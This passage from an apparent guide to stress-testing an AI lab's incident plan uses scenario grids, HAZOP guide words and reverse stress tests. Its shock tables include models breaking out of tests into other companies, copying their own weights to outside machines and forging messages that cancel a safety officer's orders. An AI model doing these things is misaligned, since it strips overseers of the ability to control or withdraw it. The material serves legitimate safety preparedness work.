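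The British case also casts doubt on a common reason for leaving out a shock, that a plan for it already exists. Between 2008 and 2019 the risk assessments repeatedly stated that the health department had a national contingency plan for SARS. The inquiry asked for the plan but never received it, and Hallett isn't satisfied that it ever existed. American officials had left out floods on similar grounds, perhaps with better justification. When a manager at Northmoor says the lab already has a procedure for something, the designer should ask to see it and find out when anyone last tried it.

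Britain has since added more general pandemic scenarios and, in 2026, assessed all 23 of its national response capabilities. But Mengesha and colleagues point out that its main risk assessment still excludes emerging risks more than two years away. This limit could easily exclude the most surprising AI events.

### What AI executives were preparing for in 2026

AI companies have started to run their own exercises. Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, reported in October that senior executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately working through what would happen after a catastrophic AI event. They expected a large event, most likely a cyberattack that cuts people off from banking, the internet, or even power and water. Many insiders thought it would come within six to twelve months. The planning included worst cases but focused mainly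 on educating members of Congress, so that the companies could shape the laws that might follow. An OpenAI spokesperson told Curi that its teams work through a range of scenarios, which are "not treated as inevitable". Anthropic declined to comment.

Past attacks are decent evidence for expecting a cyberattack. Small Wars Journal (2026) describes the 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, which disrupted the flow of oil to the US East Coast, and a campaign Anthropic identified in September 2025, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude to try to break into technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The intrusion at Hugging Face followed in July 2026. Curi adds a recent case in South Korea, where a hacker allegedly used AI tools to steal the data of tens of thousands of bank customers, then asked Claude Code where to sell it.

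None of these AI-assisted attacks cut off power or water, though. They show that such intrusions are now fairly common, which is weaker evidence about what the first catastrophe will be. The warnings are also less independent than they look. beSpacific's *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) describes an open letter from August in which OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. Curi wrote about executives at two of the signatories, so the letter and those executives' expectations shouldn't count as separate evidence. In February, the Axios newsletter *Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) had devoted a whole issue to what the first big AI-enabled cyberattacks would look like. Anyone who read about such an attack in February, August and October would now find it very easy to picture, even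 though all three were forecasts.

Experts also worry about other disasters. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), they generally fear either that people will use very powerful AI as a weapon, perhaps to help make biological or chemical weapons, or that people will lose control of it. Preparing for a cyberattack would help with some of these cases, because an AI system that has escaped control might also attack infrastructure, but it would do little for a lab whose model had helped someone make a pathogen.

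The executives probably have good grounds for their guess about the type of event, but their planning seems to use that event to test very little, which is harder to defend. A cyberattack exercise could test whether a lab can trace the harm to its own model, reach the person who can withdraw it and warn other labs, while an exercise about briefing Congress would test the company's standing in Washington. But Curi was writing about preparations for a political revolt, so the companies may well run technical drills that her article doesn't cover, and OpenAI's statement is consistent with that.

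### In defence of the obvious shock

Tversky and Kahneman accepted that ease of recall is usually a fair guide to frequency, because frequent events are generally easier to recall than rare ones.

Recent events deserve extra weight in AI. A flood from 60 years ago is still good evidence for a flood manager, because the river hasn't changed much. An AI incident from 2023 is much weaker evidence about 2027, because the models of 2023 could not have done what OpenAI's did in July 2026. A designer who draws mostly on this year's incidents may simply be using the best data available.

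Players are also likely to take a familiar crisis more seriously. Few people at Northmoor would spend the first hour arguing that a model could never break out of a test, because one has already done so. And the control team can use real details from the Hugging Face intrusion.

Labs have already prepared for a repeat of a famous incident. OpenAI overhauled its response system after July, and other labs presumably checked their own. Replaying the incident once is useful for testing whether the repair works. After that, the designer can keep the incident but change something the response depended on. Hugging Face noticed the intruder and went public, so Northmoor's players could face the same breakout with a victim that hasn't noticed anything and can't alert them.

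### Checking a list of shocks

Suppose that Northmoor's meeting produced these six candidates, and that the designer then filled in the other columns.

| Candidate shock | News behind it | Type | Assumptions it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Northmoor model breaks out of a test and into another company | Hugging Face intrusion, July 2026 | Cyberattack | A1 (evaluations catch dangers in time) |
| Criminals use a released model to black out a city | Open letter, August 2026 | Cyberattack | A1 |
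| One criminal uses it to steal bank customers' data | South Korean case, October 2026 | Cyberattack | A1 |
| A foreign state uses it against chemical manufacturers | Campaign that Anthropic identified, September 2025 | Cyberattack | A1 |
| Thieves copy the weights | None (Northmoor's last exercise) | Cyberattack | A2 (sole copy), A6 (withdrawal ends the danger) |
| Congress overrides state AI laws | Senate draft, 2026 | Change of law | A4 (reporting rules stay) |

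It helps to record the date of the news story behind each shock. A recent date is no reason to drop a shock, but it is worth asking whether anybody would have proposed it a month before the story appeared. If not, next month's news could make the list look just as incomplete. It also helps to note whether the story reported an event or a warning. The blackout comes from a letter about attacks that might happen, so it deserves less credit for being in the news than the breakout does.

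**It helps to count the shocks by type and by the assumption they break.** Five of the six are cyberattacks, and four break A1. None breaks A3, the assumption that somebody with authority is there to decide, or A5, the assumption that no rival releases an equally capable model without safeguards. The count by assumption matters more. In the American case, the list was mostly terrorist attacks, but different attacks demanded different things, so the resulting capabilities were mostly useful in any disaster. Northmoor could keep five cyberattacks if they broke different assumptions. For instance, an attacker who locks the safety officer and both deputies out of their phones and accounts would break A3.

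**Participants should write their lists alone.** Before anyone speaks, each person writes down at least one event for every assumption. This keeps the first gripping story from diverting attention from other events, much as Klein's premortem does. The lists should be unsigned. Hallett found that Britain's scientific advisers lacked the freedom to express dissent and that *groupthink*, the pull towards agreement within a group, often undermined their advice. Separate lists won't help much if everybody has read the same newspapers, so the designer should include people with different jobs. For example, a recruiter at Northmoor might list a rival hiring the safety officer and both deputies in the same week, an event no security engineer had thought of.

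The British case suggests that an easy way to start looking for shocks with no precedent is to combine parts of events already on the list. Northmoor's table includes a model that breaks out of a test and weights that end up in the wrong hands. Together they suggest a rival's unreleased model that breaks out and copies its own weights to machines all over the internet. A model as capable as Northmoor's would then be loose without safeguards, although no rival had decided to release it, and A5 would fail in a way that Northmoor could not predict by watching for rivals' release dates. Mengesha and colleagues look for missing scenarios more systematically, by collecting scenarios for every combination of a few features fixed in advance.

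A sponsor reviewing the list may immediately dismiss an unprecedented shock because they remember nothing like it. The designer can attach to the proposal a short, step-by-step account of how the shock could happen. Because a well-told story makes any event seem more likely, every proposed shock should get an account of about the same length, including those everyone already finds plausible.

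## Building a varied list of shocks and cutting it to a few

Counting types and asking more people can fix a lopsided list, but Northmoor's designer could also start from a rule that produces shocks nobody at the meeting would have proposed. Ordinary scenario analysis has no such rule. According to *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023), a review of techniques from other dangerous industries, the method gives no guidance on how to choose and combine the forces behind a scenario, so the result depends largely on who takes part.

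### Crossing a few axes

*Morphological analysis* is a way of listing every combination of a few features. The astronomer Fritz Zwicky devised it, and Ritchey (2022), in *General Morphological Analysis*, describes the modern version:

1. Choose the variables, or axes, that matter most to the problem.
2. List the possible values of each.
3. Combine one value from every axis, in every possible way.
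4. Compare the values two at a time, and strike out every combination that contains a pair that can't go together.
5. Study what remains.

The fourth step makes the method practical because people check pairs of values instead of whole combinations. Seven axes with six values each give 6⁷ = 279,936 combinations but only 756 pairs (21 pairs of axes, with 36 pairs of values in each). Striking out the bad pairs can remove 90 or even 99 percent of the combinations. A pair can be bad because its values contradict each other or are very implausible together, though Ritchey also wants people to stay open to combinations that look weird at first.

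It isn't easy to make a list of shocks both varied and short. Johansen's *Scenario modelling with morphological analysis* describes how Norwegian defence researchers used morphological analysis in a 2007 planning study. They asked who might threaten Norway, with what goal, by what method and with what means. Four kinds of actor, four goals, eight methods and six means gave 768 combinations. The researchers checked the 176 possible pairs of options for consistency, which left 12 combinations. They merged these into six classes, ranging from a strategic attack to ordinary crime.

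One of the pairs they struck out was a state taking military control of the whole country. They could think of only one candidate, Russia, and judged that it lacked the forces to do this against Norway and NATO. They also dropped every scenario of regime change, because they assumed it would require such control. A judgment about plausibility therefore removed the most extreme scenarios, even though Johansen recommends the method because ordinary scenario-writing misses rare and extreme events. Still, anyone who disagrees can find the pair, reverse the judgment and see which scenarios come back. For a stress test, it seems safer to strike out only the contradictions at first and list the merely implausible combinations separately, with the reason for each.

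The UK's Government Office for Science has applied the method to AI. Its *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) updates a set of scenarios from 2023, which the office built from five uncertainties, such as how capable AI becomes and how far countries cooperate. Two extremes for each gave 2⁵ = 32 combinations. Thirteen passed the consistency check, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. The scenarios describe the world in 2030, not sudden events, so they are more useful to Northmoor as starting situations than as shocks. In one, "Open Frontier", models that anyone can download have nearly caught up with the best closed ones. A theft of weights would matter much less there, because A5 (no rival releases an equal model without safeguards) would probably have failed already.

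### A scenario library for governments

Mengesha and colleagues used the same idea to build a *scenario library*, a list of candidate shocks gathered by a stated rule. Theirs is for governments that want to know which abilities they would need in an AI crisis. They picked four classes of threat and asked three yes-or-no questions about each:

| Threat class | Questions |
|---|---|
| Loss of control over AI | Do only a few actors have the capability? Is the harm tangible? Has AI begun to improve itself? |
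| Concentration of power | Does somebody intend the outcome? Is the actor authorised to use AI this way? Does the AI act without human approval? |
| AI and biology | Does somebody intend the outcome? Is the actor authorised? Do only a few actors have the capability? |
| AI and cyberattacks | Does somebody intend the outcome? Do only a few actors have the capability? Does the AI act without human approval? |

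Three questions with two possible answers each give eight combinations, and the team looked for a scenario to fit each one. They wanted as much variety as possible and ignored likelihood. When several scenarios fitted the same combination, they chose the most severe.

The questions are a good way to get from a well-known event to similar but less familiar ones. In the Hugging Face intrusion, nobody intended the break-in, only a few actors had models that capable, and the models acted without approval. If many actors had such models instead, thousands of ordinary customers would be running agents that might accidentally break into someone's servers, and nobody could end the crisis by contacting a single lab.

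Combining four classes with eight sets of answers should give 32 scenarios. The paper gives the library's size as 28 in one place and 29 in another, so three or four combinations apparently have no scenario. A designer who leaves a combination empty should write down why, so that readers can tell whether it is impossible or the designer just couldn't think of a scenario.

The team then listed 65 capabilities a government might need, such as the ability to cut off a model that is already in use, and compared them with the scenarios. For each pairing, a rater judges whether the scenario creates a need for the capability, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. The rater also scores how much the capability would help and how much damage it would do, each on a three-point scale.

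A government can apply any decision rule to these ratings. A "no-regret" rule counts the scenarios in which a capability is at least partly effective without severe side effects. An insurance rule counts only the gravest scenarios, and only capabilities that have no substitute. Because the ratings are kept separate rather than combined into one score, the government can change rules without redoing them.

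So far this is mostly a design. The pilot covered 13 of the 65 capabilities, and the researchers did the rating themselves, with at most two ratings for each. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked highest under nearly every rule. The exception was a rule that counts only capabilities able to change the course of the crisis. Mobilising institutions met that standard in 4 percent of scenarios, compared with 32 percent for containing a deployed model. The researchers say they consider the ranking tentative, which seems right.

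In the pilot, scenarios within a threat class also varied about as much as scenarios from different classes. The pilot was too small to establish this, but if it holds up with more raters, a designer can't infer much about what a scenario demands from a label like "cyberattack", and taking one shock from each class may give less variety than expected.

### A grid for Northmoor

Northmoor can't use this library as it is, because all four threat classes concern harm that AI does to the world, and no set of answers leads to the safety officer's resignation. The paper says that the choice of classes and axes limits what anyone can find, and that another team would have chosen differently, so a lab should base its axes on its own plan.

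Northmoor's designer chooses two axes, where the shock comes from and what Northmoor loses, and fills every cell:

| Source | Northmoor misjudges what its model can do | The capability gets out of Northmoor's hands | Northmoor can't decide, or can't warn others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own model | Gains a dangerous ability between two scheduled tests (**S1**) | Copies itself to rented machines | Forges messages that cancel the safety officer's orders |
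| Its staff | A tester hides a bad result | An engineer takes the weights to a new employer | The safety officer and both deputies resign (**S3**) |
| Criminals | Hackers tamper with the testing software | Thieves copy the weights (**S2**) | Hackers lock the officer and deputies out of their accounts |
| A rival | Publishes a technique that draws out hidden abilities | Releases an equally capable model for anyone to download (**S5**) | Hires the officer and both deputies |
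| A government | Forbids one type of safety test | Demands a copy of the weights | Repeals the reporting law (**S4**), or orders a safeguard removed and bars Northmoor from reporting it (**S6**) |

Only three of these 16 shocks come from criminals, whereas five of the six from the meeting were cyberattacks. Some cells were hard to fill. The forged messages are the kind of odd combination that Ritchey wants people to keep, and probably nobody would have suggested them in a brainstorm. The last cell holds two shocks. Mengesha and colleagues would keep only the more severe one, S6, but the designer keeps both for now because the repeal may be much more likely.

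Sixteen is still too many, so the designer merges the shocks that Northmoor would handle in much the same way under its plan, as the Norwegians merged their 12. A theft, a departing engineer, a model that copies itself and a government demand all leave a copy of the weights outside Northmoor, so S2 can stand for all of them. S1 can stand for the whole first column. S3 can stand for the forged messages, the locked accounts and the rival's job offers, which all leave nobody able to order a withdrawal. This leaves the six shocks marked in the table. The designer can still use the merged shocks when writing the details, for example by making the thief an engineer. Johansen similarly distinguishes general classes, which establish what a defence force has to do, from specific cases, which establish how much of everything it needs.

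A grid doesn't guarantee variety, though. The best-known scenarios in climate research came largely from crossing two axes, globalisation against regionalism and economic against environmental priorities. Carlsen, Eriksson and Dreborg, in *Systematic exploration of scenario spaces*, found that these scenarios were not as diverse as they could have been. *Scenario search* reports that an optimisation program found more diverse and more plausible scenarios than a grid did in a simple simulation of how neighbourhoods become segregated. Nobody has a comparable simulation of a lab in a crisis, so for now a designer who suspects a grid is too narrow can only draw a second one with different axes and look for new scenarios.

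### Guide words and incident databases

Chemical engineers have a quicker method that needs no axes. In a *hazard and operability study*, or HAZOP, people from several disciplines apply a fixed list of *guide words* to each part of a process. A University of Idaho textbook lists "more", "less", "none", "reverse", "as well as", "part of" and "other than". For the flow in a pipe, the first four give high flow, low flow, no flow and reverse flow. For time, the words give steps that come too early, too late or in the wrong order. The team looks for the causes and consequences of each deviation and checks whether the existing protections are adequate. The method began in chemical plants, but engineers now also use it on complex operations and software, according to teaching slides from NTNU, the Norwegian University of Science and Technology.

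A safety plan is also a series of steps, so the words work on its clauses. Northmoor's plan promises to "report critical incidents to the authorities by the legal deadline, so that they can warn others":

- *None*: no law requires a report any more. This is S4.
- *Reverse*: the authorities forbid the report. This is part of S6.
- *More*: every lab reports everything, and nobody at the receiving office has time to read it.
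- *Later*: the authorities do warn the other labs, a month after the report.
- *Other than*: the warning reaches the thieves.

"Reverse" is perhaps the most useful of these words, because people who worry about a law usually imagine losing it, and far fewer imagine a law that requires the opposite.

Every result from guide words bears on the plan because it starts from the plan's own text. For the same reason, guide words are weak on anything the plan doesn't mention, such as what rivals do. They also produce deviations rather than events. Given the deviation "Nobody orders the withdrawal", for example, the designer still has to work out what could cause it, and the left-hand column of the grid can suggest causes.

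Another possible rule is to sample from a database of past AI incidents. The designer numbers the entries and draws 20 at random, so that nobody can pick the ones they remember. The incidents come with realistic detail, and no sponsor can say that they would never happen. But a database contains only incidents that have already happened and that somebody reported, and an entry from 2023 may describe a model too weak to matter now. Mengesha and colleagues add that these databases sort failures by cause and harm, not by remedy, so the designer has to work out which assumption each incident would have broken.

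Catalogues of risks avoid the first of these limits because they include things that haven't happened. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used a catalogue that takes 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks and sorts most of the risks into 24 groups. Going through the 24 groups takes an afternoon and is a reasonable check on a finished grid, though a risk such as "competitive dynamics" is much less specific than an event that players can respond to.

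### Choosing four shocks out of six

Northmoor has time to run four shocks, which is also about as many as people can use. Johansen cites the scenario planner Kees van der Heijden, who advises giving decision-makers no more than four scenarios because they can't systematically consider more.

Some analysts pick scenarios that expose weaknesses in a plan, and others pick scenarios that span very different futures. *Choosing small sets of policy-relevant scenarios by combining vulnerability and diversity approaches* (Carlsen, Lempert and colleagues, 2016) combines both aims. Carlsen and colleagues tried this in a study of infrastructure in three African river basins, adding the criteria one at a time to see how each changed the selection.

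For Northmoor the first criterion is the list of assumptions. The designer marks which of them each shock breaks:

| Shock | A1: tests catch dangers in time | A2: sole copy of the weights | A3: someone is there to decide | A4: reporting rules stay | A5: no equal rival model without safeguards | A6: withdrawal ends the danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1: capability jump between tests | × | | | | | × |
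| S2: stolen weights | | × | | | | × |
| S3: safety officer and deputies resign | | | × | | | |
| S4: reporting law repealed | | | | × | | |
| S5: rival releases an equal open model | | | | | × | × |
| S6: government orders a safeguard removed and bars reporting | | | × | × | | |

Three shocks break A6 for different reasons. S1 breaks it through the programs the model has already written, S2 through the stolen copy, and S5 through the rival's model. S6 breaks A3 because the government has taken the decision away from the safety officer, even though she is at her desk.

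Only S1 breaks A1, only S2 breaks A2 and only S5 breaks A5, so any set that covers all six assumptions must include those three shocks. The fourth shock must then break both A3 and A4, and only S6 does. Of the 15 possible sets of four shocks, only the set of S1, S2, S5 and S6 covers every assumption.

Choosing S1 (a capability jump), S2 (a theft), S3 (a mass resignation) and S5 (a rival's release) would leave A4 untested, so Northmoor would not find out how its plan fares once the law is gone. Without the table, a designer might easily have chosen these four because they look varied and are easy to picture.

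The chosen set also does well on diversity, the second criterion, because its shocks come from the model, thieves, a rival and a government.

The same assumption can fail in ways that call for different responses, which the crosses in the table don't show. In S6 the safety officer can object to the order, ask for it in writing or take legal advice. In S3 nobody is there to do any of this, so Northmoor could handle S6 well and still not know who would order a withdrawal if all three people left. S6 also breaks two assumptions at once, so if the players do badly, the cause may be the lost authority or the ban on reporting. Separating the order and the ban by a few hours would help show which.

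S6 is also the shock that a chief executive is most likely to veto, since nobody wants a document on file that imagines the government behaving badly. Without it, two assumptions go untested unless Northmoor adds both S3 and S4, which makes five shocks. If there is only time for four, the designer should record which assumption went untested and who decided that. Anyone judging another lab's exercise should ask for the full list of candidates and the reason for each removal, because the four shocks that the lab ran may look sensible on their own even if an important assumption went untested.

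### Whether likelier shocks should count for more

The coverage table does not account for how likely each shock is. Many risk specialists would call this a mistake, since a lab has limited time and money. The international standard for risk management, as Saeri and colleagues describe it, advises ranking risks by impact weighted by likelihood.

Climate scientists have argued over whether scenarios should come with probabilities. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change published *Emissions Scenarios*, a set of scenarios for greenhouse gas emissions. *Emissions Scenarios* gives no probabilities and states that none of the scenarios is the most likely or the "best guess". The climatologist Stephen Schneider objected that telling policymakers a meteorite could destroy the Earth is useless unless they also know the odds. He argued that if experts declined to estimate the odds, people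 who knew less would have to.

van Vuuren, de Vries and colleagues (2008), in *Conditional probabilistic estimates of 21st century greenhouse gas emissions*, recount the reply from two of the scenarios' developers, Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic. They held that emissions depend on what societies choose, which is unlike anything in natural science, and that putting subjective odds on something nobody understands only hides the ignorance behind expert opinion. But leaving the odds blank didn't keep them blank. In 2001 two other researchers, Tom Wigley and Sarah Raper, needed probabilities for future temperatures and simply treated all the scenarios as equally likely.

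Both arguments have counterparts in AI. Mengesha and colleagues argue that forecasts are too poor to plan with. They point out that experts' estimates of when advanced AI will arrive differ by orders of magnitude, and that even the most probable scenario is unlikely to happen as described. It is therefore unwise for a lab to prepare only for the most likely shock.

By contrast, in late 2025 Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts to estimate the chance that each of 24 AI risks would cause a catastrophe by 2030, for example more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The survey had three rounds, and the experts saw one another's reasoning between rounds. The average estimates, assuming nobody takes new precautions, were 21.5 percent for dangerous capabilities, 21 percent for weapons and cyberattacks, and 16.6 percent for competition between developers.

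These figures are useful, but they are a poor basis for choosing Northmoor's shocks. The paper describes them as a summary of what experts believe, not as calibrated frequencies, and notes that small changes in the definition of a catastrophe could move a risk across the 10 percent line. The order is also uncertain, because the 95 percent intervals for dangerous capabilities (16.9 to 26.4 percent) and competition (12 to 21.6 percent) overlap. These intervals show only how far the average might shift with a different panel, and don't account for errors that all 272 experts could share. When everyone was asked to name their three greatest concerns, overreliance on AI came eighth, although it was only twentieth by severity. The paper suggests that this may partly reflect how salient some risks are to people outside their own field, which is availability bias again.

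Weighting the risks might make little difference anyway. The experts' average estimates for all 24 risks fell between about 5 and 12 percent, assuming sensible precautions. The heaviest risk would then count for roughly two and a half times as much as the lightest, a small difference compared with the uncertainty in the estimates.

Leaving out the weights doesn't make a list neutral, however. Suppose Northmoor measures how useful a safeguard is by adding up the weights of the shocks it helps against, where the weights of all the shocks sum to 1. With six equally weighted shocks, a safeguard that helps only against theft scores 1/6, or 17 percent. If the designer splits theft into three entries (criminals, a departing engineer and a model that copies itself), the list has eight equally weighted shocks and the same safeguard scores 3/8, or 38 percent. The score rises even though the risks haven't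 changed, because whoever divides the list into entries also sets the weights.

Mengesha and colleagues concede this, calling the absence of weights "a stance and not neutrality" because the make-up of the library then determines the weighting. Explicit weights, they add, would bring back the prediction problem they wanted to avoid. They argue that a bias visible in the choice of axes is better than a hidden one. That is fair, but the visibility only helps if somebody outside the team examines the axes and raises objections.

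Asking experts doesn't fully solve the problem of how to divide a list. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2019) explain in *Not all carbon dioxide emission scenarios are equally likely* that people spreading probability over several options tend to start from equal shares, so their answers also depend on the number of options. The researchers therefore asked climate experts to compare two ranges of future emissions at a time and say which was more likely and by how much. The experts disagreed widely, but they clearly did not think that all the ranges were equally likely. Northmoor's managers could compare pairs of shocks in the same way, which is easier than inventing a percentage for each.

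Probabilities are also hard to estimate because people react to forecasts. Dessai and Hulme (2004), in *Does climate adaptation policy need probabilities?*, left the title's question open and concluded that behaviour which responds to the forecast itself is largely impossible to predict. This is a serious problem for a lab too. If Northmoor's managers hear that a theft is likely and double the security budget, a theft becomes less likely and the original estimate is then too high.

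As a compromise, van Vuuren and colleagues suggest leaving the broad scenarios unweighted and estimating probabilities only within each one. It is hard to say how fast the world economy will grow, but easier to say how fast it would grow if globalisation continued. AI risk researchers ask similar questions. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) has experts suppose that a given coding task is the hardest one a model can reliably solve, then estimate the chance that a criminal group with that model could develop a certain kind of malware. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) breaks a scenario into steps and has assessors rate each step on a nine-level likelihood scale, allowing for how one step affects the next. Nobody can say how likely a theft at Northmoor is this year, but its engineers can estimate quite well the chance that thieves who already had the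 weights could get the model running within a week. That estimate helps to decide what happens in the exercise.

The dispute affects only the choice of the fourth shock. S1, S2 and S5 each break an assumption that no other shock breaks, so they stay in the set whatever their weights, as long as they are plausible at all. Suppose that Northmoor's managers put the probability of the reporting law's repeal at 20 percent, the resignations at 6 percent and the government order at 3 percent. If they chose the fourth shock by likelihood, they would run S4 and leave A3 untested, whereas if they chose by coverage they would run S6.

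Coverage is the better guide here, because the test is meant to find where the plan fails, and running S4 would not test A3 however likely the repeal is. But the resignations still deserve attention, because the managers think they are twice as likely as the order, and S6 tests them badly. Someone could check for this weakness without a full exercise by calling both deputies on a Sunday afternoon to see who answers, then asking who would order a withdrawal if both had left.

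## Working backwards from the plan's failure

So far Northmoor's designer has thought of events and then checked which assumptions they would break. In a *reverse stress test*, the designer first defines what it would mean for the plan to fail, then looks for the most plausible events that would cause that failure. This is a good check on a finished list of shocks. If the designer finds an easy route to failure that involves none of them, the list has a gap.

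Banks have recently tried this on a large scale. In 2026 the European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's biggest banks, gave 110 of them an outcome instead of a scenario, as ECB Banking Supervision's *Geopolitical risk reverse stress test of euro area banks* (2026) explains. Each bank had to devise a geopolitical crisis that would lower its capital ratio by at least three percentage points. (The capital ratio is roughly the shareholders' money as a share of the bank's assets, with riskier assets counting for more.)

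### Defining failure

The supervisors based the three points on history. In years when an EU country's banks lost capital, the median loss was around 2.25 to 2.5 points, so a loss of three is severe but plausible. A lab has no such record, so its managers have to argue for their definition.

A good definition of failure for Northmoor's withdrawal plan is that attackers are still using a released Northmoor model to break into companies 24 hours after somebody first warns Northmoor. Northmoor's managers might instead define failure as missing their one-day deadline. That is easy to measure, but they could meet the deadline and still leave a stolen copy running.

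A mistake at this stage affects everything that follows. *Reverse Stress Testing Geopolitical Risk in Corporate Credit Portfolios* (Hurlin, Lajaunie and Pull, 2026) gives a mathematical version of the ECB's test, but sets the loss at 3 percent of the bank's starting ratio instead of three percentage points. A bank that starts at 16 percent would then fail at about 15.5 percent instead of the 13 percent the ECB intended, so a much milder crisis would be enough to make it fail. The paper's method works with either figure.

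The designer also has to decide whether to measure failure before or after the response. The banks started from a loss measured before any countermeasures, then estimated how much of it they could recover. A lab's countermeasures are the plan itself, so failure has to mean that harm continues after the staff have followed the plan.

This makes it important to be realistic about what the response achieves. ECB Banking Supervision found some banks too optimistic. For example, forty percent planned to sell portfolios or other assets, which is harder when many banks are selling at once. Labs would have a similar problem if they all relied on the same security firm. The ECB also barred banks from counting on new government support, and Northmoor could sensibly adopt the same rule.

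### Searching for the worst plausible scenario

Once the designer has defined failure, the search for its causes can be a matter of judgment or of calculation. The best-known calculation comes from bank stress testing. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, wants stress scenarios to be plausible and severe, and to suggest ways of reducing risk. Breuer, Jandačka and colleagues (2009), in *How to Find Plausible, Severe, and Useful Stress Scenarios*, gave these requirements exact meanings. In outline, the analyst:

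1. describes each scenario as a list of numbers, one for each risk factor, such as interest rates or share prices;
2. uses the distribution of these factors to mark out a region of scenarios that are plausible enough;
3. searches the whole region for the scenario with the worst loss.

The advantage over a brainstorm is that nobody has to think of the worst scenario in advance.

The usual measure of plausibility is the *Mahalanobis distance*, which is how far a scenario lies from the average one, in standard deviations, after allowing for how the factors usually move together. If men weigh 80 kg on average, a 195 cm tall man who weighs 55 kg is more unusual than one who weighs 105 kg, although both are 25 kg from the average, because tall men tend to be heavy.

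In symbols, let *s* be the list of values in a scenario and *μ* the list of their averages. Let Σ be the covariance matrix, a table of how much each factor varies and how strongly each pair moves together. The distance is

*D*(*s*) = √[(*s* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*s* − *μ*)]

With a single factor, the distance *D* is the number of standard deviations from the average. If the factors follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, the likelihood of a scenario is proportional to e^(−*D*²/2), so it falls quickly as the distance grows.

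Adding irrelevant factors to the search can make the worst case look worse even though the plan hasn't changed. If the region has to contain 95 percent of all scenarios, its radius is 2.45 with two factors but 4.28 with ten. Adding eight irrelevant factors, such as rainfall and the price of copper, would therefore allow more extreme values of the two that matter. Breuer and colleagues proposed a measure of plausibility that avoids this problem.

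Traccucci, Dumontier and colleagues (2019) point out in *A Triptych Approach for Reverse Stress Testing of Complex Portfolios* that working backwards also avoids this problem. The analyst fixes the loss and looks for the most plausible scenario that causes it, so an irrelevant factor can keep its expected value and add nothing to the distance.

### An example with two factors

Suppose Northmoor scores the hacking ability of each new model. The score rises by 40 points on average from one model to the next, with a standard deviation of 20. Staff take 10 hours on average to stop an attack, with a standard deviation of 4. Let *x* be the rise in the score and *y* the time taken to stop an attack, both in standard deviations above average. A rise of 80 points is *x* = 2, and a time of 14 hours is *y* = 1. The correlation between *x* and *y* is 0.5, because a bigger rise tends to bring unfamiliar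 problems that take longer to solve.

For this example, failure means that the total damage passes a fixed limit. A stronger model does more damage per hour, so growth and delay add up, and the plan fails when *x* + *y* reaches 3. For two standardised factors with correlation *ρ*, the formula for the distance becomes

*D*² = (*x*² − 2*ρxy* + *y*²) / (1 − *ρ*²)

and with *ρ* = 0.5 this is (*x*² − *xy* + *y*²) / 0.75. The table compares three ways of reaching the limit.

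| How the designer picks the scenario | Growth, *x* | Delay, *y* | Distance | Likelihood, compared with the top row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shock growth and hold delay at its average | 3 (100 points) | 0 (10 hours) | 3.46 | 1 |
| Shock growth and let delay follow | 2 (80 points) | 1 (14 hours) | 2.00 | 55 times |
| Search every combination that adds up to 3 | 1.5 (70 points) | 1.5 (16 hours) | 1.73 | 90 times |

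The top row combines a huge jump in capability with no extra delay. That goes against the usual pattern, so the scenario is even less plausible than the jump alone. Many designers would probably start there anyway, since changing one thing at a time looks tidy.

The middle row follows a result from Breuer and colleagues. They showed that a scenario is most plausible when the factors that nobody has shocked take their expected values *given* the shocked ones, instead of staying at their ordinary averages. To see why, rewrite the distance as

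*D*² = *x*² + (*y* − *ρx*)² / (1 − *ρ*²)

The second term is never negative, and it is zero when *y* = *ρx*, the expected delay for that amount of growth. With *ρ* = 0.5, the expected delay for growth of 2 is 1, and together they reach the limit.

Sparviero and Viola (2025), in *Reverse Stress Testing for Multivariate Scenarios*, apply the same idea to markets, where a 30 percent fall in US shares would almost certainly also move bond yields and exchange rates. One version of their method, which needs almost no mathematics, takes the past days on which shares moved by about the chosen amount and averages the changes in everything else. Northmoor could likewise look up how long its staff took to respond after earlier jumps of about 80 points, if there have been any.

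The bottom row comes from letting both factors vary. Substituting *y* = 3 − *x* gives *D*² = 4*x*² − 12*x* + 12, which is smallest at *x* = 1.5. The delay is then also 1.5, longer than the 0.75 expected with growth of 1.5, so this failure takes some bad luck with both factors. But neither has to be extreme, and the 16-hour response would even meet Northmoor's one-day deadline. Two moderate shocks together can be more likely than one extreme shock, and a designer who only increases one factor at a time will tend to miss them.

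The lesson holds here because the two harms add together. If the plan failed whenever *either* factor reached 2, the most plausible failures would involve one strong shock with its usual consequence, such as *x* = 2 and *y* = 1. So the designer has to know whether two problems reduce the same safety margin. At Northmoor they do, because the damage depends on both how capable the model is and how long attackers have it.

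### Other failures that are almost as plausible

Hurlin and colleagues call the most probable failure the *design point*, a term from structural engineering. Because the second most probable failure may be nearly as likely and quite different, they also keep every failure scenario whose squared distance is within a chosen margin *ε* of the minimum. Each of these is at least e^(−*ε*/2) times as likely as the design point.

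With *ε* = 1, this means at least 61 percent as likely. In Northmoor's example, that includes every combination on the failure line from *x* = 1, *y* = 2 to *x* = 2, *y* = 1. The designer can reasonably choose among these for convenience, perhaps picking the one with the longest delay because it gives the players more to do.

In a real plan, failures that are about equally plausible may have little in common. Losing the safety officer and both deputies might be about as plausible as a theft of weights, but a fix for one would not help with the other. The banks supervised by the ECB came up with a wide range of crises that exposed different weaknesses, and the supervisors took this as confirmation that one scenario is not enough.

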